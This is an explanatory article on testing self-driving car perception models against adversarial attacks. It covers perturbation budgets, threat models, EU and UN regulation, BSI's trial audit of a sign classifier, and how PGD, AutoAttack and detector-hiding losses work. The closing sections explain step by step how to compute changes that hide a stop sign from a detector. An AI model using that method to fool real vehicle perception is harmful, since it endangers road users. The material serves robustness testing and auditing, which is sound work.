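# Choosing adversarial attacks to test AI perception in safety-critical systems

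## What an adversarial attack on a perception model is

Self-driving cars, drones and other machines that steer themselves depend on perception models, which are trained to turn data from a camera, radar or LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) into statements about the surroundings, such as "stop sign, 20 m ahead". An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what the model receives while in use, made to cause a wrong output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this as an evasion attack. The attacker may alter the digital image or something in the physical world, such as an object, the light or the sensor. Tampering with a model's training data is a separate class of attack.

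By 2004, researchers had shown that small changes to a message could get it past simple spam filters. In 2013, as NIST recounts, two groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute small changes that fool neural networks, the kind of model that now does most image recognition. Later experiments on real road signs used black and white stickers to make a classifier misread them. Developers and auditors now run such attacks as tests, and the results depend heavily on which attacks they choose.

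### From the scene to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records an image of the sign. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on car cameras, describes the steps. Light passes through the lens onto the image sensor, a grid of up to millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them, usually with two green, one red and one blue filter in each block of four. A circuit converts the measured light into numbers and sends them down a cable to an image signal processor. The processor fills in the missing colours, so that each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and it may also remove noise, crop the image or compress it.

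In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) used a test car, a Kia Niro, whose front camera sent frames of 1936 × 1216 pixels. Each pixel was one byte, so its value was a whole number from 0 to 255.

The processed image then goes to the perception model. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, such as a cropped picture of a sign. A detector also has to find the sign. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) explains that a detector's raw output can include several thousand candidate boxes. Each box has a position and size, a confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for every class the model knows. A filtering step removes low-confidence boxes and near-duplicates, ideally leaving one box labelled "stop sign".

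A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so the system does not lose the sign when the detector misses it once. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory for longer, until the car has passed it. Planning software combines the tracked objects with data from other sensors and decides to brake, and the control system applies the brakes. An error in the detector affects braking only if every later stage lets it through, so showing that an attack fools the model does not by itself show that the vehicle is dangerous.

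### The adversarial example and its budget

Write *x* for the original image as a list of pixel values, *y* for the correct label and *f* for the model. The attacker adds a change δ (delta), which gives a new image *x′* = *x* + δ. The new image is an adversarial example if

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, while δ stays within a perturbation budget.

The perturbation budget is the limit on how much the attack may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes it as *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where *D* measures the distance between the original image *x* and the altered image *x′*, and ε (epsilon) is a small number. Without a limit, swapping a photograph of a stop sign for one of a speed-limit sign would count as an attack, even though the model would be right to change its answer. The limit rests on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter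 the true content of the picture.

For images, the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, over all pixel values *i*.

A common choice is ε = 8/255. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and 8/255, about 0.031, equals 8 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel on the red face of the stop sign has the values 180 for red, 30 for green and 35 for blue. The attacker may set red anywhere from 172 to 188, green from 22 to 38, and blue from 27 to 43. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but fall only to 0, where the scale ends. A change of 8 steps is about 3% of the full range, which a person would hardly notice, but the attacker may change every pixel by that much at once and choose the direction of each change separately.

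Carlini and colleagues report that most pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small photographs, become unrecognisable at ε = 0.2, or 51 steps. At ε = 0.5, they note, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no model can do better than guess.

A per-pixel limit is convenient, but the German Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) notes that such distances match human vision poorly, because a slightly shifted or bent picture may differ from the original in many pixel values and still look less suspicious than one with faint noise. For stickers and patches, testers instead limit the area that can be changed and allow any change within it. A model that withstands attacks under one kind of limit may fail under the other.

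### Threat models

The budget is one condition among several. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it and means. Much of the literature, including NIST and the German office, uses three headings and combines access and means as "capabilities". Separating them helps when considering what an attack costs, because an attacker with plenty of money may still have no access to the car.

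An attack is untargeted if its goal is any wrong answer and targeted if its goal is a particular wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the first as *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and the second as *f*(*x′*) = *y\**, where *y\** is the label the attacker wants. For detectors, the two usual goals are hiding a real sign and making a false one appear. The choice depends on the attacker's motive. Peri and Wool imagine an attacker who wants the vehicle to stop safely so that they can steal it or its cargo. This attacker would make a false stop sign appear rather than hide a real one.

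Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters, the millions of numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model. The attacker can query it, adjusting the inputs in response to the outputs, or use a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial example on a substitute model and then using it on the real one. Transfer attacks can work because an image that fools one network will often fool another with a different design and different training data. Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars with transfer attacks because manufacturers keep their sign-recognition models closed. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

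An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the particular defence it has to beat. For example, if a manufacturer smooths every image before it reaches the detector, the smoothing may well remove a perturbation computed for the detector alone. An adaptive attacker includes the smoothing in the computation and looks for a perturbation that survives it. According to the Federal Office for Information Security, "white-box" first meant full knowledge of the model and only later came to include the defences, so a test report that claims a white-box attack should state whether the attack took the defences into account.

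Few real attackers will have the parameters of a manufacturer's model. Carlini and colleagues still assume that the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. NIST similarly justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case, but describes black-box attacks as the most practical. This disagreement over what to assume affects the choice of attacks throughout.

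Access is what the attacker can reach: the roadside, the sensor, the cable behind it, or an interface that answers queries. Means are the time, skill, equipment, computing power and money the attacker has. Two attacks that differ in any of these respects measure different things, so the survey *Physical AI* (2026) rejects direct comparison of success rates across threat models.

### A small change can be expensive and a large one cheap

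Attacker effort is the time, skill, knowledge, access, equipment and money an attack requires. It differs from the perturbation budget, although both sound like measures of how hard the attacker has to work. An attack with a smaller perturbation budget can take more effort than one with a larger budget.

A change of at most 8 steps per pixel exists only as numbers, so an attacker has to add it to the image after the sensor has captured it. Wu and colleagues did this with a small Linux board between a USB camera and the computer that ran the detector. The board added a single precomputed perturbation to the incoming frames. To repeat this on a car, an attacker would need to open the vehicle, reach the camera's data line, and have the detector's parameters to calculate the perturbation. Peri and Wool assume an attacker who needs no physical contact and instead exploits a flaw in one of the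 car's control units to get between the camera and the driver-assistance computer on the internal network. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) also assumes unauthorised access to the video before it reaches the perception model.

Pairing this much access with such a small budget is somewhat odd. An attacker who controls the data line has little reason to stop at 8 steps unless a person or program is checking the video. Peri and Wool's own tool pasted a whole stop sign into the frame.

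A white sticker on the red sign might raise the green value of a pixel it covers from 30 to 230. That change of 200 steps is 25 times the 8/255 limit, and anyone who looks at the sign can see the sticker. But putting it there takes only a printer and a moment at the roadside, and Wang and colleagues describe printed patches and posters as cheap and easy to deploy. Designing an effective pattern requires computing and some skill, though no access to the car.

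So a tester will rank the sticker as the more extreme attack by perturbation budget but the milder one by effort. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper on language models, similarly lists knowledge, constraints such as perturbation budgets, and computational effort as three distinct properties of an attack.

### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

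Testers report two main figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attack's stated goal.

An invented example shows how robust accuracy and attack success rate relate. A classifier labels 950 out of 1,000 sign images correctly without an attack. Attack A fools it on 300 of those 950, and attack B on 250. Some images are in both groups, so the two attacks together fool it on 380. Robust accuracy against both attacks is then 570 out of 1,000, or 57%, compared with 65% against A alone and 70% against B alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting, in which an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. The combined success rate is 380 out of 950, or 40%. Dividing by all 1,000 images would give 38%,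 so the report has to name the denominator.

How bad could it get? The true worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly for *every* permitted change. No test can try them all. In a frame like Peri and Wool's, with 2,354,176 pixel values and 17 possible settings for each (from 8 steps down to 8 steps up), the number of permitted changes has about 2.9 million digits. An attack is a search through this space, usually one that the model's own mathematics guides. Each failure it finds is real. Each failure it misses goes into the count as a success for the model. Hence, for the images in the test,

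measured robust accuracy ≥ true worst-case accuracy.

The 57% is an upper limit, since a better attack could only lower it. An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness: too few search steps, a bad setting, or a defence that disrupts the search without removing the weak points. This has happened often. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly found most papers proposing defences to be wrong, and NIST described the same pattern in 2025.

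Only a proof can give a lower limit on a model's robustness. Some methods can prove that no change within ε alters the model's answer, but only for the specific images examined, and the computation required grows fast with the size of the network. The Federal Office for Information Security recommended complete verification only for networks of up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers, far smaller than a typical modern detector. For most perception models, then, the tester has an upper limit but no good estimate of how far below it the true value is.

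### Rain, dirt and glare

Bad weather and a dirty lens also change what the model receives, but nobody chooses those changes to make it fail. Tests with rain, dirt or glare measure how often the model fails under naturally occurring conditions, while attack tests check whether someone could find a change that makes it fail.

The gap between these questions is large when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one deliberately. They also argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not either. This holds only for changes within the attack's budget. Low sun can push half an image's pixels to 255, a change far larger than 8 steps per pixel, so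 a model that passes every attack at 8/255 may still be useless in glare. The Federal Office for Information Security accordingly leaves natural disturbances out of its guidance on attacks and recommends analyzing them separately.

The two kinds of test overlap somewhat. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on the security of camera systems and 35 on their robustness to the environment, and found that the two groups of researchers worked in parallel with little awareness of each other. They also showed that high-dynamic-range imaging, a technique for scenes with very bright and very dark parts, can reduce the effect of an attacker shining a strong light into the camera. On the sensor that light may look much like low sun, but the attacker can time it for when the car nears the crossing.

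## Where the requirement comes from and what it leaves open

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires providers of some AI systems to guard against adversarial attacks. Cars fall mainly under UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to test their cybersecurity measures before they can sell a new type of vehicle. Neither sets a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy for models. When Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and two companies piloted an audit of a traffic-sign classifier in 2022, they had to choose the attack, the budget and the pass mark themselves.

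### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must meet this requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, or is itself such a product. A system can also be high-risk because of where people use it, for example in education or law enforcement.

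The article separates accidents from attacks, as testers do. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, such as rain on the lens. The fifth covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. This includes adversarial attacks, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The paragraph doesn't specify an attack method or set limits on what the attacker knows or may change. So a provider knows it must consider adversarial attacks, but not whether to test with a white-box attack at 8/255, a printed patch on a sign, or both.

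Nolte and colleagues point to other gaps. The Act applies to a whole AI system, while most researchers attack a model on its own. It requires accuracy but does not make clear whether accuracy is also how to measure robustness and cybersecurity. It also does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent", which matters for attack tests because an unchanged model that passes this year may fail against a better attack next year.

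Lawmakers left the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system complies. The Commission set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for these standards, including cybersecurity specifications, but Nolte and colleagues, writing that year, expected the work to take a few more years. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, prEN 18282, so following it gives a provider no presumption of compliance. Once a final version exists, most providers will probably test against whatever attacks it mentions, because following the standard is the easiest way to show that they comply.

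Certification may offer a second route, because under Article 42(2) a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. It is not settled which scheme would suit AI in cars. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a slide deck from an industry association, warns that full certification under Common Criteria, the long-established scheme for security products, may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. It recommends SESIP, a lighter scheme, applied to one well-defined AI component with its weights, surrounding code, interfaces and update mechanism. GlobalPlatform publishes the SESIP method, so it has an interest in its adoption.

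None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law got 12 more months, until 2 August 2028, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026.

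### Why the Act hardly reaches cars

Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some products from most of the Act's direct requirements, including Article 15. The exempt products include self-driving cars and other motor vehicles, aircraft and drones. The Commission instead has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the existing laws for those products. A company that makes sign-recognition cameras for cars therefore has no direct duty under Article 15. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected rules tailored to the automotive sector to follow.

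Even then, it may be unclear which parts of a car the new rules cover. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) analysed the Commission's original proposal, which would apply such rules to AI that is a "safety component", defined as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. EU machinery law adds the condition that the machine can work without the part. An emergency-stop button meets this condition, but a self-driving car's perception model does not, because the car cannot drive without it, even though its failure could kill someone. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the machinery definition may not suit these vehicles and that someone will have to decide which AI systems count as safety components.

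Article 15 will apply directly to medical devices from August 2028. Makers of AI systems that read hospital scans will then have a more explicit legal duty to consider adversarial inputs than makers of driving systems that read stop signs. Medical device manufacturers already have to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security, verification and validation. That regulation doesn't specify an adversarial attack, perturbation budget or accuracy figure either.

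### UN Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a set of cybersecurity rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), already requires testing for cars. It governs type approval, in which a public authority confirms that a type of vehicle meets the rules. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management processes. For each vehicle type, it must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. Before approval, it must perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that the protections work. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, also tests a vehicle of the type, focusing on risks the assessment rated high. If the manufacturer has not tested enough,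 the authority must refuse approval.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, but none is an attack on an AI model. The closest entries are interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's example of the latter is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The annex does include attackers adding electronic hardware to the vehicle to get between two components, as Wu and colleagues did with their small Linux board. The matching protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop an attacker from putting a sticker on a stop sign, because that attacker never touches the car.

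It is debatable whether the regulation covers the sticker. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker affects the camera only through light. But the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and the annex lists effects on the vehicle's safe operation among the possible impacts of an attack. A cautious manufacturer would read this as covering stickers, but one that considers only the listed threats could leave them out.

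The regulation also lets the approval authorities set the standard for passing. Before granting its first approval, an authority has to upload its methods, including its minimum performance levels, to a secure database. Other authorities can comment, and if they disagree, a UN working party tries to agree a common interpretation. One country could therefore require a minimum accuracy under attack before another does.

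After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. This partly addresses the problem that the AI Act leaves open with "lifecycle". If researchers publish an attack that defeats an approved camera, the manufacturer cannot simply rely on its old test results.

In a June 2023 presentation, BSI (2023) said that the important automotive regulations largely lacked AI-specific features. Regulation No. 155 still largely lacked them as amended in January 2025.

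### What the technical standards add

Manufacturers usually turn to ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, for guidance on meeting Regulation No. 155. *Automotive Cyber Security*, from the German carmakers' association (VDA), describes the standard's requirements as relevant to the regulation, and the regulation cites the standard as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The standard covers the analysis of threats and risks, including ways to rate how feasible an attack is, but it was written with conventional software in mind. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023), the paper on BSI's trial audit, found no specific guidelines for AI in ISO/SAE 21434 or in the main safety standards for cars. The standard therefore sets no perturbation budget or accuracy threshold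 for a perception model.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses safety, meaning dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, design errors or hardware faults, so deliberate attack is at most a side issue. Developers use it to derive safety requirements for their own system, and it sets no accuracy figure for all systems. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers measuring the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1 (2021) surveys existing methods and is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no binding requirements. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove robustness mathematically. A tester can take a method from the series but still has to decide which changes to the image to allow and how many failures to accept.

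There is a reasonable case for leaving these choices open. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, announces its test procedures in advance so that manufacturers can prepare. They warn that a developer could tune a system to recognise the standard test dummies without making it better at recognising real pedestrians in varied clothing. A law that prescribed one attack at 8/255 would similarly encourage developers to tune their models to that attack, and those models might still fail against a sticker. The prescribed attack would also go out of date.

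The opposite problem, leaving the choice of attack to the manufacturer, seems at least as serious. The manufacturer can choose a weak attack, or accidentally misconfigure a strong one, and report a robust accuracy that is too high. An authority would then need its own expertise to tell whether the result reflects a robust model or a poor test. Rules could avoid both problems by prescribing how to choose and justify an attack rather than which attack to use. BSI eventually moved in this direction, after trying to write requirements that an auditor could check.

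### BSI's trial audit

When the project began, BSI's head of cybersecurity in digitalisation, Silke Bargstädt-Franke, told eeNews Europe that suitable methods for checking AI in vehicles did not yet exist or were incomplete. She added that nobody could develop testing standards on paper. BSI therefore worked with ZF, a large car parts supplier, and TÜViT, a company that tests IT security. They published the results in December 2022 under the project's name, *AIMobilityAuditPrep*.

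The team drew up 50 requirements by adapting existing safety and security standards to AI. It graded each requirement using the risk levels in ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. These levels run from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest) and depend on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well a driver can control it and how severe the injuries could be.

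To choose a system for the trial, Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten driving functions, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and driver monitoring. They chose a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs but does not control the car. They rated its safety relevance as low, but it was simple to audit, easy to attack and cheap to build. This was sensible for a first attempt, though it meant trying the requirements on one of the less dangerous functions.

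The system was a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image classifier, which the team trained on a public collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The team tested only this classifier, without the detector that a real assistant would need. It also trained the model without augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images so that a model learns to cope with variation. The results are therefore not an estimate of how a commercial product would perform.

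The paper demonstrates three of the 50 requirements. Requirement 30 calls for independent training, test and evaluation data, and the model passed after a review of the documents and code. Requirement 33 calls for an explanation of the model's decisions. The team used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, on 60 random images from each class. The highlighted areas were mostly in the middle of the picture, and the team passed the model.

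Requirement 7 is the one that can involve an attack. Its full text is "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." An auditor has to specify almost every term. In the paper's three-step procedure, the auditor selects and justifies the parameters, describes the test, and then gives a pass or fail verdict. For the trial, the team measured performance as accuracy and required more than 90% to pass, reasoning that 90% would still make the assistant reliable enough. It chose heavy rain as its first worst case because heavy rain is common in Germany.

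An image-processing program added simulated rain to 2,580 pictures, and the model failed Requirement 7 by classifying only about 79% of them correctly. The margin of sampling error at that sample size is under two percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the failure. The team then replaced the rain with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses the model's parameters to search step by step for a damaging change within the budget. With a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to about 21%, and the model failed the requirement again.

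### What the 21% measures

Alagarswamy and colleagues do not say which distance the 0.3 refers to. If it is a per-pixel limit on the scale from 0 to 1, it allows a change of up to 76 steps out of 255, nearly ten times the common limit of 8.

A budget this large can alter what a person sees. In the earlier stop-sign example, the attacker could now change the red pixel from 180, 30 and 35 to 104, 106 and 111, which is grey, and do the same to every other red pixel on the sign. Carlini and colleagues reported that most pictures in a standard research dataset were already unrecognisable at a budget of 0.2. If a human driver would also have misread some of the altered signs, it is hard to count the model's errors on those signs as faults in the model.

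But the number could also refer to the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. Spread evenly over them, a total of 0.3 allows each value to change by

0.3 / √3072 ≈ 0.0054,

or about 1.4 steps out of 255. Nobody would notice that, and an accuracy of 21% would then be alarming. So the same result could mean that the model fails on pictures a person can barely read or that it fails on pictures that look untouched.

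The 21% is a little puzzling, because a well-configured PGD attack with a per-pixel budget of 0.3 would normally bring the accuracy of a model without defences close to zero. The search may have run for too few steps, or 0.3 may not have been a per-pixel limit. The paper gives neither the number of steps nor their size. It also omits the model's accuracy on the unaltered pictures, which a reader needs to calculate the attack success rate.

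The auditors' paper doesn't describe an attacker who would be limited to 0.3. It cites the 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues that made PGD a standard test. They used 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for colour photographs. The digits are nearly pure white on black, so they stay readable after a large change to every pixel. The auditors may have carried over the value for digits, though nothing in their paper confirms this.

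The verdict depends largely on the attack budget. As the budget grows from zero, accuracy under a strong attack falls from its level on clean pictures to the level of guessing. A model that scores above 90% on clean pictures must therefore fall below 90% at some budget. The model will pass if the auditor sets the budget below that point and fail if the auditor sets it above. To defend either verdict, the auditor must justify the budget on grounds outside the test, such as what a plausible attacker could do.

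The 90% pass mark has a similar weakness. It was justified by how well an assistant needs to work in common weather, but an attacker can concentrate on the sign that matters most, and an average over all signs can hide the resulting errors. If the 2,580 pictures included 60 for each of the 43 classes, a model could misread all 60 stop signs, get everything else right, and still score 97.7%. A separate pass mark for each important sign would catch this failure.

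The wording of Requirement 7 allows either weather or an attack as the worst case. A manufacturer could therefore test a camera in the rain, pass, and claim to have met the requirement without running an attack.

Alagarswamy and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of how an audit could work, and state that experts would have to justify the parameters for a real system. The main objection to their attack is that PGD altered the digital images directly. They recognise this, and write that physical attacks pose a larger threat in reality and that testing against them is more important. BSI's web page *Automated driving as an AI application area* gives an example in which attackers project traffic signs onto buildings or show them on electronic billboards. A car's camera system would detect such a sign as real. Because the picture of the sign may be normal, a limit on pixel changes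 can't describe the attack, and BSI suggests that the car would need to use the context to reject the sign.

### From test criteria to a process

BSI followed the trial with a second project, again with ZF and TÜViT, called AIMobilityAudit, which was due to run until September 2024. According to the trade site B2B Cyber Security, it aimed to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations. BSI hoped eventually to produce a technical guideline that could contribute to the UN's vehicle regulations.

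The result seems to have been more general. The consultancy ADVISORI, in *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, describes it as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria, and adds that significant gaps remain in verifiable requirements. The title of BSI's 2025 guideline, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*, also suggests a general process. This choice is understandable after the trial, because a written process can require a manufacturer to justify a figure such as 0.3, whereas a fixed list of attacks would need constant revision.

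In January 2025, BSI submitted the guideline in Geneva to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, which is also responsible for Regulation No. 155. The meeting's documents, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2025), also include a French paper on how to evaluate and certify transport systems that contain AI. Submission did not make either document binding, and neither changed the regulation.

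According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party's parent body had already recommended in June 2024 that manufacturers validate and assess AI systems before deployment. In June 2025 it adopted terms of reference for an informal group on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* shows that in January 2026 the group was still working on definitions and collecting use cases. Canada's representative praised the group's work but warned against treating regulation as mature enough.

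BSI has moved on to a broader project, a draft framework called A5 for auditing AI systems in general, which it published in July 2026. The security firm usd reported in *A5* (2026) that the public could comment until 31 August. For vehicles, the next milestone on the UN calendar is a reference document on AI, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for submission in June 2027.

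## The case for testing with the strongest known attacks

BSI's auditors ran a single attack, PGD, and measured 21% accuracy. A stronger attack might have lowered that figure. Many researchers think a tester should always look for the stronger attack and design it with full knowledge of the model and any defence around it.

Advocates of testing with the strongest attacks also argue that secrecy does not last. A carmaker can keep a model's parameters confidential, but it also installs them in every car of that type. Someone can buy a car and try to read the memory of its control unit, an employee can leak the file, or an attacker can train a substitute on the model's outputs. A test result that depends on the parameters staying secret loses its value once they leak, and cars stay on the road for many years. This is a practical reason for Kerckhoffs' principle, on which Carlini and colleagues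 rely.

The same researchers point to a long record of defences that looked good under weak attacks and failed under stronger ones. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), this happens because an attacker needs to find only one way through a defence, whereas the defender has to show that there is none.

Finally, accuracy under a weak attack describes the risk only from people who would use that attack. The worst-case accuracy within a budget covers every attacker with that budget and goal, including one who later invents a stronger attack. Testing with the strongest known attack gives the closest estimate of that worst case. Whether anyone would attack a car this way is a separate dispute.

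### Projected gradient descent

PGD works like training in reverse. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to make the loss rise. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

*L* = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model is 90% sure of "stop sign", the loss is 0.105. At 26% it is about 1.35.

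The attacker then needs the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value, which states how fast the loss would change if that value rose a little. Calculating it takes the model's parameters, which makes PGD a white-box attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update for a per-pixel limit in a form equivalent to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj( *x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)) ).

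Here *x*ₖ is the image after *k* steps, ∇*L* is the gradient and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, +1 or −1. Proj, the projection, moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may run for 1,000 steps.

The stop sign pixel from earlier has values of 180 for red, 30 for green and 35 for blue. The attack starts from the original image, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient is +0.0004 for red, −0.0001 for green and +0.0002 for blue, the first step follows those signs and gives 182, 28 and 37. If the signs stay the same, the pixel reaches 188, 22 and 43 after four steps. A fifth step would give 190, 20 and 45, but the projection returns the pixel to 188, 22 and 43. Green moves as far as red, although its gradient is four times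 smaller, because the budget applies to each value separately and moving green less would not let the other values move further.

Changes this small work because there are so many of them. If the average size of the gradient is 0.0002 per value, one PGD step of 2 on a 32 × 32 colour image, with its 3,072 values, raises the loss by about

3,072 × 2 × 0.0002 ≈ 1.23,

from 0.105 to 1.33, and the probability of "stop sign" drops from 90% to about 26%. That is a straight-line estimate. The real loss curves as the pixels change, so PGD takes many small steps and calculates a fresh gradient each time.

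### What AutoAttack adds

With PGD, the tester must choose the step size and the loss, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to these two choices. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune.

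Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget to search the permitted space quickly. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

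The two versions of APGD differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which has a weakness when a model is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives its top three labels scores of 12, 9 and 4, which it converts into probabilities of about 95%, 5% and almost nothing. Multiply every score by 100, and the classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but the top probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

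DLR = −(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, the ratio is −3/8 before the multiplication and −300/800, the same number, after it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries nine wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the tester then checks whether that change fits the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks.

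The variety matters because a tester who runs only one attack may pass a model that another would break. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero. On another, FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

### Attacking a detector

These attacks assume one label per image. A detector produces several thousand candidate boxes, so the loss has to change. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must lower the score of every box that would report it. Suppose twelve boxes overlap the sign and the filter discards any box below 0.5. Pushing the best one from 0.95 to 0.30 achieves nothing if the next still scores 0.93. One suitable loss is therefore

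*L* = −max (*c*ᵦ · *p*ᵦ), over all boxes *b* that overlap the sign,

where *c*ᵦ is the confidence that box *b* contains an object and *p*ᵦ the probability that the object is a stop sign. Raising *L* pushes down whichever box is currently highest. To make a false sign appear, the attacker instead raises the score of one box in a chosen place.

The filter that removes weak and duplicate boxes makes yes-or-no decisions, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can calculate the gradient on the boxes before the filter but should measure success on the boxes that remain after it. For a sticker, the projection instead returns pixels outside the sticker to their original values and lets those inside take any value from 0 to 255. The tester also has to define success, including how far a box must overlap the sign and for how many frames in a row the sign must stay hidden.

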